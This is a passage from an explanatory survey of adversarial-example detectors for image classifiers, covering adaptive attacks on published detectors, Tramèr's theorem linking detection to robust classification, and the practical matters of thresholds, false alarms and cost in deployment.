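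In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples. Three used an extra neural network or extra layers, three used principal component analysis, two used other statistical tests, and two relied on randomness or blurring. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with no, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector.

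Six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who simply used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images remained visually indistinguishable from the originals for every detector. (For two of the ten, the batch test and the layer-by-layer principal component analysis, the paper describes no adaptive attack, because the oblivious one was enough.)

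An adaptive attack can be simple, as the one against the blurring detector shows. The detector replaced each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 window before classification. This undid 80% of low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, and high-confidence ones survived only with about three times the usual change. But a convolutional layer can compute the same average, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur and the classifier as one slightly deeper network and attacked that. On average, the attack needed no larger a change than it did without the blur.

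### The dropout detector

The strongest of the ten came from Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed the kernel density score. It uses dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs the input through the network L times with different random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary:

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

where Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from one random run, and both sums cover all L runs. If every run gives the same prediction, U is 0. The detector flags the input if U exceeds a threshold τ. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02.

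With two classes and two runs, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give U = 0.75 − 0.745 = 0.005, so the input passes. Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) give U = 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, so the detector flags the input.

The detector did well against oblivious attacks. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%, and 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples, whereas most of the other detectors did worse on photographs than on digits.

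Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack reused the combined classifier that had defeated the trained detectors, with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's logit, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

They traced the failure to the attack's objective. U is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during a search, while logits usually vary by only about one order of magnitude. Their attack multiplies its loss by a constant to balance it against the size of the change to the input, and no single constant works for a loss that varies this much.

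The second attempt dropped the score from the objective. Carlini and Wagner fixed several random dropout settings, each of which gave an ordinary network, and looked for an image that all of these networks assigned to the target class. If enough of them agree, the original network will very likely give the same answer under other random settings, and U will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

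It did need larger changes. The average L2 change on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, and considered randomness the most promising direction for later work. (They also call 3.68 the largest change that any of the detectors required, although their own figure for kernel density on MNIST is 3.81. Kernel density did not work on CIFAR-10 at all.)

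If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to catch most adaptive attacks. A successful attack proves that someone can evade the detector within the stated budget, but a failed one may be due to a strong detector, a badly chosen loss, or too short a search. Gong and colleagues' detector, for example, had withstood its developers' adaptive attack and then failed every time against Carlini and Wagner's.

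### When the two goals pull apart

An attack can also fail because of the choice of λ. In this invented example, three altered images are within the budget. A loss below about 0.69 means a probability above 50%, which achieves the goal.

| Altered image | Model loss | Detector loss | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools only the model | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 3.1 | 30.1 |
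| Passes only the detector | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.51 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Does both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The attacker wants the last image, which fools both the model and the detector, but the search selects it only at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 the search selects an image that the detector flags, and at λ = 10 it selects one that the model still classifies correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already reached while missing the other. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and a value that works at the end of the search may not work at the start. In the worst case, no single value works throughout.

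The selective and orthogonal attacks, which Lapid and colleagues later used to test RADAR, avoid the need to choose λ. The selective attack targets only the model until the model outputs the target class, then targets only the detector until the model no longer outputs that class.

With this approach, a step towards one goal may undo progress towards the other. The orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Suppose an image has only two values. The best direction for fooling the model is (3, 1), and the best direction for passing the detector is (−1, 1). These directions partly oppose each other, so moving along (3, 1) would make the detector more likely to flag the image. Removing the opposing part leaves (2, 2), which still helps fool the model and, for small steps, leaves the detection score unchanged.

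Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attacks on four published detectors that nobody had fully broken. These were trapdoors, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), Dense Layer Analysis (which trains a classifier on the protected model's internal activations), and SPAM (which looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels). SPAM was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds only if the model both predicts the attack's target, a randomly chosen wrong class, and the detector passes the image. The table shows results for the better of the two attacks.

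| Detector | Success in the original tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

Even when the detectors flagged half of all clean images, most attacks succeeded with perturbations of up to 8/255. The evidence is strong for trapdoors and Dense Layer Analysis, whose developers confirmed that the images evaded their detectors. It is somewhat weaker for SPAM, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. The CIFAR-10 attacks took only a few minutes on a single graphics card.

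Neither attack was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at a budget of 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37.4%. Against trapdoors at the same budget, with half of all clean images flagged, the orthogonal attack reached 93% and the selective attack 50.5%. A researcher who tried only one could have badly underestimated the danger. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new detectors.

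The orthogonal attack also stalls if the two directions are exactly opposed, because removing the opposing part leaves nothing. This could happen with a detector that measures what an attack has to change. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports a possible example from outside image classification. The target is a model that predicts future video frames before a system acts, and the detector measures how far these predictions stray from the model's normal output. Its AUC against oblivious attacks was 89% at the smallest budget and 100% at the larger ones. As the attacker gave more weight to evasion, the AUC fell below 50%, but the measured damage to the predictions also fell by about three quarters, from 0.279 to 0.064. The detector's own developers ran this test using a weighted sum, so a better search might preserve more of the damage.

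### Why combining weak detectors added little

Combining several weak detectors doesn't necessarily make a strong one, even though an image that evades one may not evade the rest. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) combined three of the ten detectors (the separate classifier, the branch and kernel density) and flagged an image if any of them did. The attacker only has to lower the highest of the three scores, so the same kind of combined objective works. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three, but people still couldn't see the changes.

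They also attacked each detector separately and checked how often the results passed the other two:

| Attack designed for | Passes the separate classifier | Passes the branch | Passes kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Branch | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

This transfer is probably only part of the reason the combination added so little, though He and colleagues suggest it as the explanation. The other two detectors usually catch an image designed to evade only kernel density. The combination fails mainly because an attacker can prepare for all three at once.

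Detectors designed to complement each other did not do much better. He et al. tested 100 images from each dataset, leaving out those the model already got wrong. On MNIST, evading feature squeezing with both colour reduction and smoothing took an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, evading the combination took 0.601, less than the 0.945 for colour reduction alone. An image that evades the combination should usually also fool the model after colour reduction, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Every such figure is only an upper limit on the smallest change an attacker needs.

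The third design they attacked was an ensemble of specialists, in which one classifier covers all ten digits and others cover only digits that attacks tend to confuse. Disagreement among the classifiers lowers the system's confidence and marks the image as suspicious. The attack made every relevant classifier agree on the wrong digit for every image tested. This took an average change of 2.50, about 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

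Retraining a detector on the images that evade it can fail in the same way. In one experiment, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) attacked a detector, retrained it on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images, and repeated the process. After each round, the attack still found new images that evaded both the detector and the model. This is a reason to be cautious about the much better results that Lapid and colleagues report for RADAR, which is trained in a similar cycle.

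### Attacking without the detector's parameters

An attacker can defeat a detector whose parameters are secret by transferring adversarial examples from their own copy, as happened with the extra class. Carlini and Wagner repeated that test with the branch detector on MNIST, again training the attacker's copy on separate data. 84% of low-confidence adversarial examples that evaded the attacker's copy also evaded the defender's detector. The rate rose to 98% for high-confidence examples, whose changes were 28% larger but still invisible to people.

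For the dropout detector, the corresponding rate on MNIST was 90%, rising to 98% when the attacker increased the average change from 3.68 to 4.23. The rate was high even before that increase because the attack already had to work for random settings that the attacker couldn't predict. Dropout thus made an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as one without it, which Carlini and Wagner count in dropout's favour.

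These tests assume that the attacker guesses the right type of detector, but an attack can still succeed when the guess is wrong. In He and colleagues' table, images designed to fool the branch detector passed the kernel density detector 92% of the time, although the two detectors work in very different ways.

### A test procedure

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with recommendations for testing, and later failures suggest some additions. A thorough test of a detector includes these steps:

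1. **Run a strong oblivious attack.** FGSM and JSMA alone are too weak, as the trained detectors' results on CIFAR-10 showed. A detector that fails at this step needs no further testing.
2. **Run adaptive attacks with several losses.** These should include a weighted sum with many values of λ, the selective and orthogonal attacks, and at least one loss designed for this particular detector. If the detector uses randomness, the attack should average over many random settings. If it rounds or counts, the attack needs a smooth approximation.
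3. **Run a transfer attack.** The tester trains a second detector on separate data, attacks it, and submits the results to the first. This step is informative if the oblivious attack failed and the adaptive one succeeded, because it shows how much protection secrecy adds.
4. **Run a black-box attack on the whole system.** An attack such as Square Attack uses only outputs, so an uninformative gradient can't stop it. If it succeeds more often than the adaptive attack, the adaptive attack was badly designed.
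5. **Use more than one dataset.** MNIST is not enough. Kernel density was among the best detectors there and useless on CIFAR-10.
6. **Report error rates at a fixed, low false positive rate.** Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. For adaptive attacks, the most useful figure is the share of all attempts that both fool the model and pass the detector.

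A useful detector and a useless one can have the same accuracy. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images.

The tester should also increase the budget and check that the attack becomes more successful. If the budget covers the whole colour range, an attacker can replace the panda with an ordinary photograph of a gibbon. The model will classify it as a gibbon, and there is nothing for the detector to find. So if a much larger budget barely helps, the attack is probably failing for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength.

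Publishing the code lets others repeat these tests. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in their 2017 study because they had no public code.

### What detectors from 2025 and 2026 report

The recent image detectors described so far vary widely in how well their developers tested them against adaptive attacks. Falcon, in the second-to-last row, was not described earlier.

| Detector | Attack that takes the detector into account | Result reported as |
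|---|---|---|
| Prediction Inconsistency Detector (2025) | One objective, λ = 1 | AUC |
| Teacher and students (2025) | One objective, 12 settings for the balance | Success rate at 10% false positives |
| KoALA (2025) | One objective aimed at both distances | Plot of the changes, no detection rate |
| Perturbation consistency (2026) | One objective that also rewards stability | AUC |
| Falcon (2026) | Three strategies | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
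| Sliding mask, FeatureLens and U-CAN (2025), functional attribution (2026) | None for adversarial examples | – |

*A Few Large Shifts* claims strong detection "under standard attacks", but an operator cannot infer from this how well the detector would work against an adaptive attack.

Falcon has the most thorough tests in the table. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents it for use with commercial image services that reveal only labels and confidence scores. Falcon adds noise to a copy of the input, mostly outside the regions that matter for the correct answer, and checks how much the model's output changes. A small network chooses the strength of the noise for each image. The noise should disturb the model's prediction for an attacked image but not for a clean one, because attacked images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes.

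The adaptive attackers knew both Falcon and the protected model. One strategy confined the attack to the important regions, where Falcon adds little noise. Another added a detector loss to the attack's objective, and the third used the attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues. The table gives detection rates for PGD at 8/255, with a 5% false positive rate. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. In the last row, Falcon had trained on images from only 10 of the 1,000 classes.

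| Dataset | Oblivious | Confined to important regions | Combined objective | Orthogonal or selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 90.5% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 99.0% | 98.4% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 93.1% | 92.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| CelebA | 92.5% | 90.1% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, limited training | 82.3% | 81.1% | 52.9% | 51.9% |

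On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that Falcon missed rose from 7% to more than 30% when the attacker had complete knowledge of it. These figures don't support the claim in Shen and colleagues' summary that Falcon can maintain its accuracy against such an attacker. Falcon still did better than five older detectors in a further test with the orthogonal attack, catching 64% of the adversarial examples. RS, which compares the labels of many noisy copies, caught 58%, but it flagged about 10% of clean images and needed about 1,000 queries to the model for each input. CNet, which reconstructs the image from the predicted label, caught 48%, and MIAED, which uses a small control model, caught 10%. Feature squeezing caught only 0.14% and MagNet 1.26%, while each flagged 5% of clean images, so both flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

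The remaining detection rates may also be too high. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 75/255, Falcon's AUC fell only from 91.4% to 87.5% against the combined objective, and from 92.2% to 88.0% against the attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues. A budget of 75/255 lets an attacker move every colour value by almost 30% of the full range, so it would be surprising if the increase helped so little. Shen and colleagues take the small drop as a sign of robustness, but the PGD search took only 40 steps, and a longer search or a better loss might find images that this one missed.

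### How realistic is full knowledge?

Defenders often reply that real attackers rarely know this much. Han and colleagues argue that tests without access to the model better reflect real threats. They also consider it equally important that a detector works with different kinds of protected model. Shen and colleagues point out that people who attack commercial services usually can't see the model's details. On six such services, Falcon caught 78% to 96% of attacks that ignored the detector. (The test used only 100 clean images, so a false positive rate of 5% amounts to five pictures.)

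An attacker with no copy of the model, no knowledge of the detector and only one attempt is much weaker than the attacker in these tests. A detector that stops such weaker attackers may be worth having even if an expert could evade it.

But the transfer results show that an attacker can succeed without the detector's parameters, and public control models such as CLIP make it easier to build a good copy of the detector. The operator also can't measure what an attacker knows. A detector that has only passed oblivious tests may stop working once someone publishes or leaks its design, and the operator couldn't have predicted this from the earlier detection rates. Testing with full knowledge avoids this uncertainty because an attacker who knows less can't do better than the best attack with full knowledge, although nobody can be sure of having found that attack.

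## What theory says about how hard detection is

Attacking a detector can show that it fails, but not whether a better one could succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within distance ε could use it to build a classifier that is just as robust at distance ε/2. Researchers know roughly how good the best robust classifiers are, so they can use this result to judge claims about detectors.

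### What counts as robust detection

The theorem treats the protected model and its detector as a single system f, which either names a class or rejects the input. For a clean sample x with the correct label y, f is robust at distance ε if two conditions hold:

- f(x) = y, so the system accepts the clean sample and labels it correctly.
- For every input within distance ε of x, f either answers y or rejects the input.

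Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean samples that meet two conditions. The system must accept the clean sample and classify it correctly, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. It must also either reject or correctly classify every altered version within the perturbation budget, including those no known attack would find, so a single evading image makes the sample count as a failure.

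### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr's classifier, g, has no option to reject. Given an input z, it works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f names a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return the class that f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Suppose f is robust at distance ε on a clean sample x with correct label y, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If f accepts z, it must output y, because z is within ε of x.

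If f rejects z, the search always finds an input that f accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input x′ first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. Since f accepts x′ and is robust on x, it must label x′ as y. So g outputs y either way, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

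An invented example on a number line shows why the distance halves. Let ε be 8, and let a clean image of a panda sit at 0. The system labels points from −2 to 2 "panda" and points from 9 upwards "gibbon", and it rejects everything else. It is robust on this image because no point within 8 of it is labelled "gibbon". If an attacker moves the image to 4, the system rejects it, and g searches the points within 4 of it, from 0 to 8. All the accepted points in that range are labelled "panda". If the attacker moves the image to 6, g searches from 2 to 10 and may find a point labelled "gibbon" first.

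Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest codeword.

The proof gives no guarantee for clean samples that f wrongly rejects. These samples violate the first condition, so they already count as errors in f's robust accuracy, and a false positive rate of 5% lowers the guarantee by at most 5 percentage points. On such a sample, g searches nearby or guesses and may still be right, so its accuracy on clean samples is never lower than f's.

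### A slow search that needs no new data

Nobody could run this classifier as described. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient search would be much faster, but the proof needs a search that finds an accepted input whenever there is one. (A fast search would still be a useful test. If it starts from a rejected image and finds an accepted one with the wrong label, it has found a successful attack on the detector at distance ε.)

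The proof explicitly constructs a robust classifier from a finished detector, using more computation but no more training data. This makes the theorem more informative than a proof that a robust classifier exists, which most researchers already assume because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures.

Tramèr thinks robust classifiers are probably not limited by computation, which would make such a classifier more surprising. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. He also points out that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is achieving this on new images.

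Later work gives some reason to doubt this. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence which computes further after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. However, the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and doesn't show that a longer search would help with photographs.

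The theorem does not rule out detection. It sets no upper limit on how robust classifiers can be, and any progress on classifiers leaves room for better detectors. It also allows detection to be substantially easier than classification, by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. For example, a detector at 8/255 only has to match a classifier at 4/255.

### The same argument in reverse

Tramèr also proves a converse by building a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier g that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs g on the input and searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that g labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns g's label for the input.

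This works for the usual distances between images because the midpoint between the clean sample and the attacked input is within ε/2 of both. Since the midpoint is that close to the clean sample, g labels it correctly. If g mislabels the attacked input, the search will therefore find a point with a different label, and the detector will reject the input.

This direction, unlike the other, reduces accuracy on clean samples. The detector also rejects those that lie too close to a boundary between classes, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy would give a detector that mishandles 21% of clean samples.

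A certified classifier can replace the exhaustive search, because it comes with a method for proving that its answer is the same everywhere within some distance of an input. The method sometimes fails even though the answer is constant, which leads to extra rejections. (The Certifiable Taboo Trap guarantees detection only for certain sizes of change, so it meets Tramèr's definition only if the system handles all smaller changes too.)

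The best certified results at the time closely matched the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector 37% at 8/255. At twice these perturbation limits, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that the reduction means less here, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. Given enough time, one could certify a robust classifier by checking every point.

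### Checking a claim

Developers usually report separate error rates instead of robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr combines them into a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean samples)

The bound is conservative because it counts some samples twice, such as those that the model mislabels and the detector also flags. An AUC alone is not enough for the calculation.

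Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, and its detector flags 5% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks at 8/255. Robust accuracy with detection is then at least 85%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. That would have been a record in 2021, when the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255.

By 2026 the comparison was less clear. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers only at 8/255, where the leading model reaches 73.71% accuracy, compared with 93.68% on clean images. (Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.) The leader's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 73.71% and 93.68%, and is probably in the mid-80s if it falls fairly evenly as the budget grows. A detection claim equivalent to 85% accuracy at 4/255 is therefore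 no longer remarkable, but one equivalent to 95% would exceed even the leader's accuracy on clean images.

The standard budget for ImageNet is 4/255, so the comparison is direct. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a record accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, using a model with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images. Tramèr's construction adds no data, so a detector trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would be surprising even if it implied a much lower robust accuracy.

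The check also casts doubt on RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues trained against attacks on itself. On CIFAR-10, adaptive attacks at 16/255 succeeded at most 2% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 5%. If the protected model mislabels 5% of clean images, these rates imply a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than 14 points above the RobustBench leader. More likely, a better attack would succeed more often. Falcon's results are easier to believe, because it caught 66.5% of attacks with a combined objective at 8/255, which under the same assumption implies only 56.5% robust accuracy at 4/255. Falcon's figures could still be wrong, even though the accuracy they imply is plausible.

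### The review of published detectors

Tramèr first applied the check to 13 published detectors and found that 11 of them implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art. The final version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, added one more detector, and the count became 12 of 14. These are the results for detectors described in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
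|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

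"Far beyond" fits some of these results better than others. The gap is only 4 points for Grosse and colleagues, and one ImageNet detector not in the table counted as exceeding the state of the art with 7% against 5%. Of the two detectors that did not exceed it, one implied 66% when the best classifier had 79%, and the other implied 30% when the best classifier had 55%.

Tramèr attributes most of the excessive claims to weak testing. Most developers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector, and his calculation treats their results as if they held for every attack. The detector he added in 2022, by Raghuram and colleagues, had been tested against adaptive attacks, but its claims were among the least plausible. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 were a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of at most 20%, and a miss rate of at most 19% for attacks within an L2 budget of 4. These figures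 imply 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%.

On MNIST, the same developers allowed an L2 change of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could usually submit a clean image of another digit and stay within that limit, so the reported miss rate of at most 5% suggests the attack was weak.

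### Attackers with limited knowledge, queries or time

A detector can fail Tramèr's definition and still be useful if no real attacker can find the images that evade it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats don't justify making a model robust, because an attack is unlikely or there are better safeguards outside the model.

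Tramèr's construction doesn't work for a detector that relies on limits to attackers' access or computing time. Suppose there is a mislabelled image within the perturbation budget that the detector accepts, but it is too hard for attackers to find. The classifier built from the detector searches with full access to it and unlimited time, so it may find that image and return the wrong label. The detector can therefore be safe in practice without yielding a robust classifier.

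A secret key can limit what attackers find. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes protecting a classifier with a simple transformation based on a secret key, and the same could be done for a detector. If there are 100 possible keys, and each has one evading image that works for no other key, the detector fails Tramèr's definition whichever key the operator picks. But an attacker who doesn't know the key and has one attempt succeeds only 1% of the time. If one image evades the detector under every key, keeping the key secret doesn't help. The transfer attacks of Carlini and Wagner suggest that separately trained detectors are much closer to this second case.

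A limit on queries works similarly. An attacker who sees only the system's outputs may need thousands of queries to find an image that evades detection, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between an image that takes ten queries to find and one that takes ten billion.

A separate theory covers attackers with limited computing power. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) drops the perturbation budget. In its model, the defender publishes a classifier with a small error rate e, and the attacker returns a batch of inputs of any kind. The defender must accept batches of clean samples. For every attacker within the computing limit, the defender must either reject the batch or misclassify at most a fraction 7e of it. If e is 1%, up to 7% of the answers in an accepted batch may be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single altered image hidden among a hundred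 clean ones.

They prove that every learning task in their framework allows at least one of three things:

- a defence of this kind
- a transferable attack, which produces inputs that look like clean data and fool every defender with limited computing power
- a watermark, which is a hidden weakness that lets the owner of a model recognise copies of it

Transferable attacks exist for some tasks. Głuch and colleagues construct one from fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Their attacker needs less computing power than the defender. For such a task, no detector with the stated resources can work. If a task has a bounded VC dimension, however, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the permitted classification rules can label in every possible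 way. Large neural networks are so flexible that guarantees based on this measure offer little reassurance about them.

As a rule of thumb under the theory's assumptions, if an attacker can run T steps of computation, a defender who can run about T² steps can build a defence whenever one exists. Against an attacker with a million steps, about a trillion steps would be enough.

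## Running a detector: thresholds, false alarms, cost and repeated queries

An operator has to choose a threshold before the first attack, usually using only clean inputs. Han and colleagues suggest measuring the detector's scores on clean samples and picking the value that a fixed share of them exceeds, such as 5%. With 10,000 clean images, that threshold falls between the 500th and 501st most suspicious scores. *Input threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange guide to securing AI systems, similarly recommends testing the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable.

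The operator should set the threshold using clean images that neither the protected model nor the detector has trained on. Networks tend to be more confident about their training images, so a threshold based on those images may be too low for new ones. Even with new images, the false-alarm rate only approximates the target. Feature squeezing, for example, flagged 8.3% of clean ImageNet pictures instead of the intended 5%.

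Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate takes far more clean samples than setting one for a high rate. If the operator uses the highest score among 1,000 clean images as the threshold, the actual false positive rate will be 0.1% on average, but one time in twenty it will be above 0.3%. If the operator uses 100,000 clean images and sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it, the actual rate will usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

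### What an AUC of 99% can hide

AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that flag half of all clean inputs, but an operator uses only one. Two invented detectors, each with an AUC of 99%, show how much this matters. Detector A's scores for clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of the same width. Detector B scores 1% of clean images above every attack and the rest below every attack.

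| False positive rate | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 0% |

B could be a detector whose control model confidently misclassifies 1% of clean images. We can't tell from Han and colleagues' average AUC of 99.29% on CIFAR-10 whether their detector is more like A or B at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### How many alarms are real

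Attacks are rare in most services, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. The table shows the same calculation for a false positive rate of 0.1%, first with the 95% detection rate and then with the 58% that detector A reaches.

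| False positive rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |

At one minute per alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first row would take 835 hours a day, enough work for more than 100 people, while those in the second row would take about 18 hours. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 95%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one clean input in 10,000. Most of the image detectors described earlier were tested at a false positive rate of 5% or reported only as an AUC, so their published results are of little use for predicting how they would perform in such a service.

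### When clean inputs change

A threshold, like a reference set, becomes outdated as legitimate inputs change. If the clean scores of detector A shift by half a standard deviation towards the suspicious end, a 5% false positive rate becomes 12.6%. A 0.1% rate becomes almost 0.5%, which would give the service nearly 4,800 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Such a shift therefore raises the false positive rate proportionally more when the threshold is strict.

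The overall false positive rate also doesn't show which users get flagged. Suppose 1% of a service's clean inputs come from people with an unusual camera, and the detector flags 5% of these but only 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but half of all false alarms fall on that 1%. An honest user whose pictures always look odd may be rejected repeatedly, and an operator who sees only the overall rate has no reason to investigate.

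OWASP recommends treating some unfamiliar inputs as novelties rather than threats. Its example is a self-driving car that encounters a newly released car model. The system can still recognise the new model as a car, so it can let the input through or log it for later.

Operators can watch for drift by tracking the share of inputs flagged each day. A sudden rise may come from a new camera or from an attack, so someone should examine a sample of the flagged inputs before changing the threshold. Resetting the threshold automatically from recent traffic is risky because an attacker could send many slightly odd inputs, wait for the threshold to rise, and then submit the real attack.

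### What each comparison costs

Every comparison takes extra computing. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues warn in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* that defences must not overburden the existing infrastructure. The main types of detector differ in where they need this extra computing.

A control model adds one run of a second network per input. The two models can run side by side, so the user waits longer only if the control model is slower, which it often will be. On ImageNet, for example, Han and colleagues use ViT-L/16 as the control model, a much larger network than the ResNet50 it protects, although they call their detector lightweight.

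Comparing altered copies of an input needs no second network, but the protected model has to run again for every copy. Feature squeezing with three squeezers takes four runs instead of one, plus the filtering. An operator who pays an outside service for each query would pay four times as much. Paying per query for RS, which needs about 1,000 queries per input, would be too expensive in most applications.

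A neighbour search runs the protected model only once and uses most of its memory and computing time to store and search the reference set. A detector that keeps 512 features for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images stores 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes, for every layer it examines. An exact search goes through all of them for each new input. Approximate searches are faster but may miss some neighbours, while the Mahalanobis distance needs no search.

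### Detecting attacks from power consumption

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures how much power the chip uses, without changing the model or its input. The method is for small models on microcontrollers, the simple processors inside many devices. A manufacturer may buy such a model as a compiled program and have no access to its internal values. But the device's owner can put a resistor in its power supply and record the voltage across it while the model runs. An attack changes the values the network computes, which slightly changes the power the chip draws.

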